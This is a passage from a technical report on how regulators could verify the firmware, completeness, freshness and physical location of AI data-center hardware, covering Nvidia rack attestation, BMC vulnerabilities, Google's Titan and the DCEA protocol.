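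Nvidia's BMC collects the reports, but Nvidia describes no signature over the whole collection. The verifier therefore receives separate signed statements and has to determine whether they all come from the same tray and cover every component in it.

Verification also requires reference values. Nvidia publishes these as signed reference manifests in a format called CoRIM, each containing one or more sets of approved measurements. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that, in the IETF's terms, the company is both the endorser and the provider of reference values. Customers may build their own verifiers using these values. The same guide describes a separate root certificate for the manifests, so a thief who stole a device key could not use it to sign a false manifest. Nvidia still owns both roots, and it does not support attestation certificates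 from anyone else on these roots of trust (Nvidia, 2026).

A customer who doesn't want to run a verifier can use the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks the evidence and returns a signed token. Version 3 of the token format contains an overall result and details for each device, according to Intel, whose own service follows the same format. A hospital deciding whether to send its data may need only the overall result, but a regulator would want the details, because an overall failure looks the same whether the cause is a half-finished update or a GPU with unknown firmware.

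Other vendors' tools cover other parts of the machine. The management controllers in HPE's servers check expansion cards and directly attached storage drives through the same Redfish interface. Nvidia's template for documenting a confidential server, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, assigns the evidence for the server platform to the manufacturer or integrator, who shares responsibility for the GPU evidence with Nvidia. So no single vendor can supply reference values for the entire machine, and somebody has to write a policy that combines several vendors' verdicts.

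Few standards exist for that policy. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers who spoke at the Confidential Computing Summit in June, listed inconsistent implementations and gaps in attestation policy standards among the problems they had met. The CoRIM format is also unfinished. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* follows the sixth draft and says this may change when the IETF finalizes the specification. Another draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, proposes a common format for the results of attesting an Intel confidential virtual machine combined with a confidential GPU. It is an independent submission for information only, so the IETF does not endorse it.

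### Components that never report

If a verifier checks only the components that the BMC lists, the BMC can omit one and all the remaining reports can still pass. This is the selective reporting that O'Gara and colleagues described, but within a single tray. The omission can also be accidental. A verifier that treated Nvidia's example list as complete would check five roots of trust and never request the TPM's quote.

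The verifier needs its own list of the rack's devices, ideally one made when the rack was installed. It should identify individual devices as well as types, because Nvidia's manifests leave out serial numbers. Nvidia provides one set of reference values for both switch chips in a tray, since both should run the same firmware, so two reports from the same chip would both match. A verifier that only counted matches could therefore receive 54 good reports from fewer than 54 devices. To rule that out, it also has to compare certificates or serial numbers.

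The reliability of such an inventory depends on who made it and who updates it after repairs. If the operator does both, the regulator is trusting the operator's records instead of the BMC, which may be no better.

### Evidence that is out of date

A nonce prevents the reuse of an old report only if the verifier chose it. Nvidia requires the client to generate a new nonce for every request to its BlueField network devices. The nonce is optional on the switch tray's second path. If the BMC uses its own nonce, the verifier cannot tell from the report whether the root of trust signed it after the verifier's request.

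As with a single GPU, the measurements may be older than the signature. Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements*, which lists the measurements that each root of trust returns, labels the entries for the two stored copies of a component's firmware "cached".

A rack is harder to check than a single GPU because its components' reports come from different moments. If a verifier checks the trays one after another, an operator could change firmware just before or after each check. Every report could then be true when the component signed it, even though the whole rack was never in an approved state at any one time. Sending all the requests at once and setting a deadline for the answers would leave less time for such changes. But the BMC handles requests as tasks that take time, so the deadline has to allow for honest delays.

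Frequent rechecking limits how long a change can go unnoticed. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which anonymous owners rent out GPU servers through a company called Manifold Labs. Each server has to answer a new nonce about every 72 minutes, so a server that changed state just after a check could run for more than an hour before the next one.

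### Parts from different machines

Each of the five roots of trust in a switch tray has its own key, and its report isn't linked to the others, so five genuine reports could come from five different trays. The measurements include the root of trust's serial number and a tray identifier, but neither has a reference value, and Nvidia tells verifiers to ignore measurements that lack one. A verifier that follows those instructions would learn that five approved components exist somewhere, but would rely on the BMC for the claim that they share a tray.

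Nertney and Gilson's open problems also include binding separate components into trusted subsystems, so that nobody can relay a report from another machine or substitute one part for another. An enrollment list helps if it records which serial numbers belong together, but it can't show that a part hasn't moved since enrollment.

Manifold's servers go further by nesting the GPUs' signed reports inside the CPU's. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects the GPU reports and places them in a field of the CPU's attestation statement, which the CPU then signs. After that, nobody can separate the two or swap in another GPU's report. But the CPU signs whatever the software puts in that field, so the link between the CPU and these particular GPUs depends on the software having fetched the reports from the attached GPUs. The verifier has to infer that from the software's measurements.

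### Missing and outdated reference values

Each root of trust in a switch tray returns 64 measurements. Of these, 28 have reference values, 24 are unused, and the other 12 hold details such as serial numbers, version labels and build dates. Fully checking the nine switch trays therefore requires 1,260 comparisons (9 trays × 5 roots of trust × 28 values), plus nine TPM quotes.

A machine that nobody has tampered with can still fail these comparisons. Components keep two copies of their firmware, and an update first replaces the inactive copy. After the machine restarts from the new copy, a background process overwrites the old one, which may take a few minutes. The reference values assume that both copies are identical, so a verifier that checks a tray during those minutes finds a mismatch even though the update was approved. The BMC and the FPGA also share one manifest, and Nvidia says operators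 must update them together for a valid comparison, unless both releases contain the same FPGA firmware.

A check can fail because of a fault in the manifest. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the GB200 describes one measurement that the GPU computes from its firmware and some additional state. The manifest takes its value for that measurement from the GPU's certificate, which holds only the firmware measurement. If the two values differ, a plain comparison would fail on a healthy GPU, and Nvidia lists no workaround.

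Other firmware may have no reference value. In release notes for the GB300, NVIDIA (2025) lists four firmware bundles for the switch tray, three with a manifest and one, for the CPLDs, without. A verifier can ignore those chips or reject the tray for lack of evidence about them. If it ignores them, it should record that in its verdict, because a match on every report would not then show that every chip runs approved firmware.

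An outdated set of manifests can also cause the opposite error, making a verifier reject new firmware that Nvidia has approved and keep accepting old firmware with flaws that Nvidia has since fixed. Downloading new values isn't enough to keep up, because the format changes too. Nvidia warns verifiers not to assume that the number or order of measurements will stay the same between firmware versions. Nvidia's *Changes in This Release* for its ConnectX cards lists a change to their manifests among the changes that broke compatibility or ended support.

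### When every report must pass

A rack has nine switch trays with six attesting parts each, so the trays produce 54 reports. Suppose that each report from an honest machine matches its reference values with probability 0.999, an illustrative figure because Nvidia publishes no such rate. The chance that all 54 match is then 0.999⁵⁴, or about 0.947, so a rule that every report must pass would reject about one honest rack in 19. Adding one report from each of the 72 GPUs brings the total to 126 per rack, or just over 1,000 for eight racks.

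| Number of reports | Chance that all match | Chance of at most one mismatch | Mismatches a rule must allow to pass 99% of honest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 94.7% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 126 | 88.2% | 99.3% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 73.6% | 4 |

For all 1,000 reports to match 95 percent of the time, each would need a match probability of about 0.99995, or one false mismatch in roughly 19,500 reports.

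These calculations assume that mismatches are independent, and many would not be. One faulty manifest for the switch chips would make all 18 of them fail the check at once. Correlated errors make fully clean rounds more common than the table implies, but when a round goes wrong, much of the data center fails the check at once. The operator would then be under great pressure to switch the check off.

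False alarms also make real ones harder to recognize. Suppose one rack in 1,000 has been tampered with and attestation always catches it. In 1,000 racks, the strict rule would flag that rack along with about 53 that had not been tampered with, so a failed check would mean tampering less than 2 percent of the time. Staff who investigate dozens of failures and find an unfinished update each time will start to approve flagged racks without investigating.

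As the table shows, tolerating one mismatch among the 54 components cuts false rejections from about 5 percent to 0.14 percent. But it also lets an attacker run anything on one component of their choice in each rack. If the attacker picks a BMC, they also control how the other reports from its tray reach the verifier.

Exceptions for a named cause are safer than a quota, though each still weakens the check. A verifier could ignore the inactive copy of the firmware to avoid false alarms after updates, but it would then miss an old, vulnerable version stored there for later use. Nvidia's measurements also record whether, and how many times, anyone has installed a debug token, a credential that opens a component for debugging. If the reference value for that record is zero, as seems likely, a board that a technician once debugged for good reasons would fail every check from then on. The operator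 would ask for a permanent exception, and if the regulator agreed, it would lose the measurement that reveals later debugging of that board.

Retesting is easier where it works. A mismatch caused by an unfinished copy should disappear within minutes, whereas tampered firmware fails again unless the attacker has restored the original in the meantime. A sensible policy might be to retest first and only then grant an exception, limited to one identified device and one measurement, with an expiry date. Someone has to run this process for thousands of components. The process also becomes part of the trusted computing base, because anyone who can approve an exception can make a failing machine pass.

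### Joint appraisal of CPU and GPU

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, addresses a smaller version of the same problem by appraising an Intel confidential virtual machine together with the Nvidia GPUs attached to it. Intel also lets customers check GPUs alone but prefers the joint check because, it says, a GPU by itself isn't a complete confidential computing solution. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, which suits a conventional server. Checking 72 GPUs would take nine requests and another rule for combining the results. The joint check also wouldn't cover the GB200's Grace CPUs, which are not Intel processors.

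Manifold's network uses the service. A validator, one of many independent parties that check the servers, sends the nonce to a server, which returns the nested CPU and GPU evidence. Validators have no access keys for Intel's service, so they forward the evidence to Manifold's key broker, which sends the CPU part to Intel. If Intel confirms it, the broker itself checks the boot measurements and the GPU report. The server may receive work only after passing these checks. At first boot, the broker also withholds the key to the server's encrypted disk until attestation succeeds.

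Patidar and colleagues say that spreading the checks over several validators reduces the risk that one party manipulates the results. That is true for collecting evidence, but every verdict still passes through the same broker, so a compromised broker could approve a bad server no matter how many validators forwarded its evidence. Patidar and colleagues work for Manifold Labs and Intel, the vendors of the system they describe.

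Intel's service is separate from the cloud provider, which helps a tenant who distrusts the provider. It is less independent of the hardware makers, because Intel is appraising its own CPUs and the reference values for Nvidia's closed firmware can only come from Nvidia. A second verifier that uses the same reference values may catch an error in the first verifier's software, but it would repeat any error in the values.

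### A formal account of combined evidence

Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, approach the problem mathematically. The two researchers, who work for the computer maker Dell, start from a set of components S = {C₁, …, Cₙ}. A function A turns the set into a single proof π, and a function V takes the proof and the set and returns 1 if the proof is valid for it. They want proofs to combine, so that the proof for two groups together follows from the proofs for each:

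A(S₁ ∪ S₂) = A(S₁) ⊕ A(S₂)

Here ⊕ stands for the operation the chosen cryptography provides. The order of the components should not matter, and adding a component should not require new proofs for all the others. Their main construction is a Merkle tree, which hashes every component, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. Showing that one component belongs to a tree of 1,000 takes only about ten hashes. They also consider cryptographic accumulators, whose proofs stay the same size however many components there are, and signature schemes that combine many signers' signatures into one.

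This could make evidence from a large cluster much more compact, but it helps less with the problems a rack-scale verifier faces. The function V takes S as an input, so the verifier must already know which components should be present, and a proof can be valid even if the set is incomplete. Sun and Evans also require the proof to stay the same as long as the system hasn't changed. A nonce would make each proof different, so a separate exchange around the proof has to establish freshness. Changing one component also changes the final value of the tree, so comparing only that value is another all-must-pass rule.

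The Merkle version also has a technical gap. Sun and Evans sort the hashes before building the tree so that the components' order doesn't matter. A new component's hash can fall anywhere in the sorted list and change how all the later hashes are paired, so in general nobody can compute the new final value from the two old final values, as the equation requires. They give no implementation or measurements to show how a working system would solve this problem.

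### Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin

Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is supposed to work as a single trusted execution environment. Nvidia says the rack encrypts the links between CPUs and GPUs, the NVLink connections among GPUs and the PCIe connections to other devices, at close to normal speed. NRAS would verify that the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload match reference measurements from Nvidia. Customers could run this check online or on an isolated network, or rely on stored results. The trade report *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* repeats the main security claims.

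All of this comes from the vendor, and no outside team appears to have published a test of the rack's encryption, attestation or speed in confidential mode. Outside study of the H100 mattered because Gu and colleagues found the exposed command details. In their June talk, Nertney and Gilson still described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, and they presented Nvidia's solution.

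If the design works as Nvidia describes, it could help with binding. Chips that hold keys for a shared encrypted link have at least exchanged messages, which five unrelated signatures can't show. A regulator would benefit only if the reports revealed which chips share keys. The claim about workloads would matter even more, because current GPU reports leave the workload out, but it needs to be defined more precisely. Nvidia can supply reference measurements for software that it distributes, but not for a training program that a customer wrote, so the customer or the regulator would have to provide those measurements.

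Some of the rack's other selling points make a complete inventory harder to maintain. Technicians can remove and replace trays while the rack is running. The rack can also operate with some trays missing, route traffic around an offline switch and update software without stopping. These features reduce downtime, but they also mean that the correct list of components can change during normal operation, and that a tray may be missing either because it is under repair or because the operator doesn't want the verifier to check it.

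## The management controller beneath the host's software

The baseboard management controller (BMC), which collects the signed reports in Nvidia's racks, is a separate computer on the server's board. It has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. Moore (2026) explains in *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, that the BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any host firmware runs, and keeps running after the host shuts down, until the mains power is cut.

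Operators need BMCs because a large data center holds thousands of servers, and technicians can't carry a keyboard and screen to each one that crashes. Through the BMC, administrators can remotely restart a server, reinstall its operating system, update its firmware or see that a fan has failed. A single login gives access to nearly all of this. Security software on the host can't monitor the BMC, and reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks doesn't remove an intruder from it. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, warned in joint guidance with the National Security Agency that operators often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for BMCs.

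Customers who rent whole servers may be able to control the BMC too. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* describes an internal channel that gives anyone with full privileges on the host direct access to its BMC. Operators can disable this channel. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) reports a related flaw in Ironic, a program that clouds use to manage whole servers. The flaw could let a user with permission to deploy a server send commands to that server's BMC.

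### Governance functions that depend on the BMC

| What the BMC does | Governance function that depends on it | What a compromised BMC could do |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the host on and off | Availability, since a server has to be running to answer a check | Keep a server off during a check, or shut down servers that comply |
| Writes firmware | Keeping firmware at an approved version | Block an update, or install an old version with known flaws |
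| Changes startup settings | Keeping secure boot switched on | Switch secure boot off |
| Reads sensors | Telemetry, such as power draw, that shows how hard the chips are working | Report false readings |
| Carries attestation traffic | Remote checks by a regulator | Withhold, delay or misroute reports |
| Could carry license messages | License renewal | Block renewals or orders to stop |

Nvidia researchers tested the danger to firmware and settings by examining a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), a supplier to much of the server industry. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that they found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits. Starting from the BMC, they gained control of the host's operating system without any of its passwords, and confirmed that they could turn off secure boot. AMI then patched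 the flaws.

A regulator might still detect such a change through measured boot, because the TPM on an Nvidia switch tray signs a record of some startup settings. The regulator would first have to confirm that the record includes the secure boot setting.

A BMC's self-reported version number is much weaker evidence. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malicious code in the firmware of an HPE management controller. According to Moore, it simulated a firmware upgrade and stayed in place, so an administrator could believe that an update had removed it.

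Sensor readings have a similar weakness. Nvidia lists signed reports on its switch tray's firmware and startup settings, but none on temperature or power draw. A verifier that reads these figures through the BMC has no signature from the sensor to check. An electricity meter outside the server would give a separate figure for power draw, provided the owner doesn't also control the meter.

Hardware licensing is still at the design stage, so how renewals would reach the chips is undecided. If they passed through the BMC, a compromised BMC couldn't forge one without the licensing authority's signing key, but it could block renewals, and the chips would stop when their licenses ran out. An intruder could idle a data center this way, but nobody would gain unlicensed computing time. If chips instead ran until they received an order to stop, a compromised BMC could discard the order and the chips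 would keep running. Licenses that expire by themselves are therefore safer for the regulator, although they make the operator more vulnerable to sabotage.

### Documented flaws

The best-documented flaw that attackers have used is CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC SPx firmware. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed it in March 2025. It let a remote attacker bypass the BMC's login, which broke the assumption that only people with valid accounts could administer the server. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives AMI's severity score as 10.0, the highest possible.

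On June 25, 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. The alert doesn't identify the attackers or their targets. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a deadline of July 16 for applying the vendor's mitigations or, if there were none, stopping use of the product. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first BMC flaw in the catalog.

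Recent flaws in Supermicro servers affected the signature check on new BMC firmware. In January 2025, the company patched a flaw that let an attacker install firmware Supermicro had not approved. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reports that researchers at the security firm Binarly then bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. They tested an X12STW-F board and an X13SEM-F board. They also defeated the next fixes for both, and Supermicro released further patches in January 2026.

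In each round the check accepted an image containing code that Supermicro had not signed. The check depended on the false assumption that a valid signature covered all the important code the BMC would run. On the X13SEM-F, the modified code ran even with the board's root-of-trust feature enabled.

In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) concludes that the latest patches fix these problems, with two reservations. Supermicro did not replace its firmware-signing keys. And on the X13SEM-F, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, so someone who already has full control of the BMC might bypass them.

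The September 2025 flaws have moderate severity scores. The Hacker News (2025) gives 6.6 for CVE-2025-7937 and 6.4 for CVE-2025-6198, while Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* rates CVE-2025-7937 at 7.2. CISA's assessments, in the records from GCVE (2025) and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), list no exploitation of either flaw.

These scores are a poor guide to the risk a regulator faces. Binarly's score reflects the attacker's need for high privileges, which are an obstacle for an outsider but which the server's owner already has. AMI's login flaw scored 10.0 but would give the owner no new access, whereas the Supermicro flaws would let the owner run BMC firmware that the manufacturer never approved.

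Nvidia's GPU boards have their own management controller, the HGX Management Controller, which is separate from the server's BMC, but this separation can fail. GCVE's record for CVE-2025-23337 describes a flaw in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller. NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* describes the same kind of flaw in Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23337* lists a severity of 6.7 for the newer systems, and its *CVE-2024-0114* lists 8.1 for Hopper. Neither page records any exploitation. Either flaw would have undermined a scheme that relied on the GPU board's controller as an independent check on the BMC.

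By 2026 researchers were finding AI servers whose BMCs anyone on the internet could contact. In May the security company Lava searched the internet for controllers that use IPMI, an older management standard, and found 36,872. Of these, 24,650 disclosed a scrambled form of an account password before login. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) notes that the weakness is in the standard, so no patch exists. Lava estimated that an attacker could recover about a third of the disclosed passwords.

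Two of the servers belonged to a US company that rents out GPU machines and still had their factory passwords. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), eight GPUs could try every password of that type in an estimated hour. The company had in effect assumed that outsiders could not reach the BMCs or that the factory passwords were strong enough. Lava stopped after recovering the passwords and reported the problem, and the company closed off the exposed access. Elsewhere, one exposed login page displayed a ransom note, though nobody has confirmed that the attacker encrypted any data.

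These accounts show that attackers can take over BMCs, and that fixing a BMC's defenses can take a manufacturer several attempts. None of them describes an attacker tampering with attestation.

### Signed reports on a compromised BMC

A compromised BMC can't forge a component's firmware report or reuse an old one, because the component signs each report, including the verifier's nonce, with its own key. The BMC can still falsify sensor readings, its own logs and the list of devices it manages, because the component doesn't sign those.

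The BMC can also substitute a genuine report from another machine, unless something links the component to its server. Delay also gives a cheating owner time to restore approved firmware before the component produces its report.

Withholding reports is the simplest form of interference and the hardest to tell apart from an ordinary fault. To use illustrative figures, suppose a regulator checks 10,000 servers every day and each fails to answer 1 percent of the time for innocent reasons. About 100 reports would be missing each day, too many to treat each one as a violation.

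If the regulator investigates only after three misses in a row, independent faults would trigger about one false alarm every 100 days, since 10,000 × 0.01³ = 0.01. But a server could then repeatedly answer one check and ignore the next two, leaving almost three days between reports. Over 30 days it would miss 20 checks, while an honest server would miss 0.3 on average, so the regulator should count total misses over time as well as misses in a row. It would also need a separate rule for network failures, which could stop thousands of honest servers from reporting at the same time.

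A second route for reports would help against an intruder who controls only the BMC. A GPU can also send its report through software on the host, as it does when a tenant checks the GPU from a confidential virtual machine. The regulator could then compare the reports from both routes. But an owner who controls the BMC and the host could block both routes.

### A separate root of trust for the BMC

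The security chip beside the BMC on Nvidia's switch trays signs with a key that the BMC can't use, so a compromised BMC can't sign a false report about its own firmware. If the chip measures everything the BMC loads, its reports should reveal unapproved images like those that Supermicro's checks let through.

The chip does not detect flaws in approved firmware. A server vulnerable to the AMI attack could have been running genuine, unmodified firmware, and its measurements would have matched the approved list until someone removed that version. A report on the stored image may also miss code that an attacker adds only to the running BMC's memory.

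A matching report does little to constrain an owner under scrutiny, because the owner can log in normally and use the approved firmware to restart hosts, change settings or block messages. The regulator would need approved firmware that restricts even administrators, for example by refusing to install old versions. Ordinary BMC firmware is designed to give administrators full control.

### Isolated management networks

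Nvidia advises operators to put BMCs on isolated networks and never expose them to the internet. This would have blocked the remote attacks that Lava warned about. Isolation is harder when the BMC and the host share a network port, as they do on many servers. Network World reports that a reset or a configuration error can then give the BMC an address on the wrong network. A dedicated management port reduces this risk.

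Private networks also contain many weak controllers. Before Moore's 2026 research, an attacker could enter about 12 percent of the BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password. The flaws he found raised that to about a third, compared with 21 percent of devices on the internet. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Moore's totals include decoys, which he found made up 22 percent of the internet hosts. The internal figures come from customers of his company, runZero, and may not represent AI data centers, but they are still a reason not to rely on isolation alone. Moore recommends giving each BMC its own network segment where possible, so that an intruder in one can't easily attack another.

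Isolation doesn't protect a regulator from the network's owner. The owner decides which requests enter the network and which answers leave, without having to compromise any BMC. A regulator could install its own line to the building, but the owner could still disconnect it at the server. Encryption would hide the contents of messages and reveal tampering, but it wouldn't stop the owner from blocking them.

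### Open firmware

OpenBMC is a shared open-source project, so outsiders can read its code instead of relying on the manufacturer's description. Cloudflare, which runs its own servers, calls proprietary BMC firmware less transparent and harder to maintain. Published code could also let a regulator calculate reference values itself instead of taking them from the manufacturer, provided that anyone who builds the firmware from the same code gets an identical result.

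Open code still contains serious errors. In 2021, Google researchers reported a login flaw in OpenBMC with a severity score of 10.0. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed further critical flaws that let attackers bypass authentication or gain higher privileges. Network World notes that Supermicro's newest servers, Nvidia's BlueField network devices, Intel and Google all use OpenBMC code, so a single flaw can affect several of them. Such a flaw could cause a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several mechanisms at once. A regulator who bought servers from two manufacturers so that their protections would be independent might find the same vulnerable code in both.

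Proprietary firmware has this problem too. Moore's research produced 123 confirmed findings, which he grouped into 35 draft advisories across eight vendors. runZero lists Dell, HPE, AMI, Supermicro and Fujitsu products among those affected.

An owner can also modify open firmware and install the modified version, unless the hardware blocks unapproved versions. A regulator would still need a signed measurement to know that the code running on a particular server matches the published code.

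### Google's Titan

Google's design combines several of these defenses. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Titan, a security chip that sits between the memory holding a server's startup firmware and the parts that load it, including the BMC and the CPU. Titan rejects unauthorized updates and can block old versions that Google no longer trusts but that a signature check alone would accept. It also reports measurements to Google's control plane, the central software that manages its machines, and servers with the wrong measurements can't join production.

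Titan has its own power components and reset signals, so a fault or an intruder elsewhere on the board can't easily disable it. Google says its latest designs can rebuild a whole machine's firmware from one working Titan chip, so the machine can recover even if an attacker destroys the other firmware.

Google restricts the management connection as well. While a machine is on, its BMC accepts only two encrypted, authenticated network protocols. For servers built to another company's design, a Google processor relays the management traffic, so security doesn't depend on that company's login system. When a customer stops renting a whole server, Google restarts it and checks measurements from across the machine before the next customer uses it. If these controls work as described, they would address much of the risk from weak BMC logins and malicious customers. The evidence is Google's own account,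 which gives no test results for the BMC protections.

Google Cloud acknowledges that someone who tampers with the wiring on a board can bypass a root of trust that sits outside the main chip. It adds a second root of trust, called Caliptra, inside the chip package, where tampering is harder. The Nvidia switch tray's separate security chips also sit outside the main chip, so a regulator who relied on them would need a way to detect whether a server had been opened.

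Google's threat model includes dishonest technicians and administrators, and the design requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. The design doesn't protect outsiders from Google as a company, because Google builds the board's design, runs the verifier, chooses the approved firmware and controls the management network. If Google were the party being checked, it could change the rules that decide which machines enter production.

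A regulator would need Titan to answer nonces that the regulator chose, and would need its own list of approved versions. Google could still block the answers. The regulator could have more control if the multi-person rule were extended so that Titan required the regulator's signature as well as Google's on every firmware change. Google then couldn't install new firmware alone without defeating the chip, though it could still switch the server off or refuse an update that the regulator wanted.

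## Proving which machine and which building a report came from

Google can rely on Titan's reports partly because it knows which servers it owns and where they are. An outsider who receives a report over the internet lacks that knowledge. A CPU's report identifies the chip, its microcode and the software that started inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), but the chip would produce the same report in a guarded data center or in someone's basement. A genuine GPU report may also come from a different server than the CPU report that accompanies it.

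*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of Google's Intel-based CVMs. Google publishes the firmware that starts them. Anyone can boot that firmware on their own Intel server and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud, because the report doesn't include Google's signature.

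An owner can exploit this gap by relay, presenting genuine evidence from one machine as if it came from another. Binding defends against this with a cryptographic or physical link showing that two pieces of evidence come from the same machine.

### Physical attacks that the vendors exclude

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, an attack they published at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attack requires physical access to a server, less than $1,000 of equipment and, according to the Ritual author, about 15 minutes. The researchers observed traffic between the CPU and its memory and recovered a key that signs attestation reports on Intel machines. They then forged a report containing meaningless measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

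The attack showed that memory encryption does not necessarily protect secrets from someone who can watch the memory connection. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the weakness to a design choice that makes identical data at the same address always encrypt to the same result while the key stays the same. Intel's older consumer version varied the result with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

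WireTap, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, worked on servers with older memory and cost about the same. The researchers used a forged report to join the test version of a blockchain network that admitted any machine with valid evidence, and they received a secret meant only for genuine members.

A forged CPU report also undermines evidence about GPUs. Manifold's servers link a GPU to its host by putting the GPU's report inside the CPU's. Someone who can forge the CPU's report could put a genuine GPU report from any machine inside it, and the two would appear to come from the same server.

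Neither CPU maker regards this as a flaw to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope despite the research. The Ritual author reports that AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware update. Intel can't repair the encryption with a microcode update, so existing chips will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

Because of the exclusion, the vendors' guarantee depends on physical security, but a standard report gives a verifier no evidence of that security.

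### Data Center Execution Assurance

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose supplying that evidence with a protocol called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). Most of the team works at Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in CVMs. DCEA combines two roots of trust. The chip maker vouches for the CPU's report, and the facility operator vouches for a TPM by certifying the key that identifies it.

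In an ordinary cloud, the provider runs the host software and gives each virtual machine a virtual TPM. The CVM requests a report from the CPU and a quote from the virtual TPM. Both record how the same virtual machine started, so a verifier can compare them.

| What the record covers | TPM registers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 0 | Launch measurement | Launch digest |
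| Firmware data and settings | 1 and 7 | Runtime register 0 | None |
| Operating system kernel and boot settings | 2 to 5 | Runtime register 1 | None |
| Applications | 8 to 15 | Runtime register 2 | None |

The two records don't always match directly, so software in the CVM may first have to reconstruct comparable values from the TPM's log of startup events.

DCEA has a stronger version for bare-metal servers, where a customer rents the whole machine and installs its own hypervisor. A verifier then has no reason to trust any of the software beneath the CVM, so the protocol relies on a physical TPM:

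1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program, and records the results in the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key and seals it to those results, so that the key works only if the host started with the approved software. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public half of this key.
3. The CVM places a hash of the same public key in its CPU report.
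4. The verifier sends a nonce, collects the CPU report and the virtual TPM's quote, and checks the whole chain: from the CPU report to the sealed key, then to the physical TPM, and finally to the operator's certificate.

The main aim is to stop what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, in which a dishonest host runs the CVM on its own machine but takes the TPM evidence from a server in a reputable data center.

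Matching registers alone can't rule this out, because two machines with identical software have identical values, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge. The hash in the CPU report is also limited evidence, because the CVM receives the virtual TPM's public key through the host and so can't verify that the TPM is in the same server. The defense therefore seems to depend on the approved software at the data center, which must not produce TPM evidence for a CVM running elsewhere. A verifier has to know how that software behaves as well as recognize its hash. Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and startup firmware to be open source so outsiders can inspect them.

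### The proof and the prototype

Rezabek and colleagues argue formally that DCEA is as good as an ideal TEE that can prove it is in the cloud, even if an attacker controls the host's software and every message. Their appendix sketches a proof, and one step relies on a conjecture from AGATE, an earlier framework. The argument also assumes that nobody can forge CPU or TPM signatures, nobody has physically tampered with the hardware, and the operator issues honest certificates.

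The assumption about signatures is awkward because TEE.fail, one of the attacks that motivate the work, makes forgery possible. An attacker who extracts a key from their own CPU can forge reports that agree with evidence from elsewhere. The forged reports would still carry that CPU's identifier, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip. A verifier could catch the forgery by checking the identifier against a list of the operator's CPUs. Rezabek and colleagues mention the identifier, but their verification steps don't include this check.

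They built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five providers they surveyed that fully supported both versions. In 500 runs of each operation, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a quote, and a physical TPM took 0.55 seconds. The CPU's report took 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on a local bare-metal server, and comparing the records took 0.2 seconds. The team added the faster figures to get a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, but the slower ones add up to 1.85 seconds. Either delay would be tolerable for a check that runs once per client session.

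AMD's current design fits less well because SEV-SNP records only the virtual machine's state at launch. It has no counterpart to Intel's runtime registers, so most of the comparison in the table is impossible. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* suggests a partial substitute: embedding hashes of later software in the guest's startup command. Arm's design has suitable registers, but no chips using it are on the market. On Microsoft's Azure, the obstacle is an extra layer of software beneath the guest. According to Rezabek and colleagues, the CPU and TPM records in such systems cover different components and can't be matched.

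### Lists of approved CPUs

An operator can make a simpler claim by signing a list of the CPUs it owns. Every CPU of the relevant types has a unique identifier, which appears in its report or in the maker's certificate. The verifier checks the report as usual and then looks for the identifier in the operator's list.

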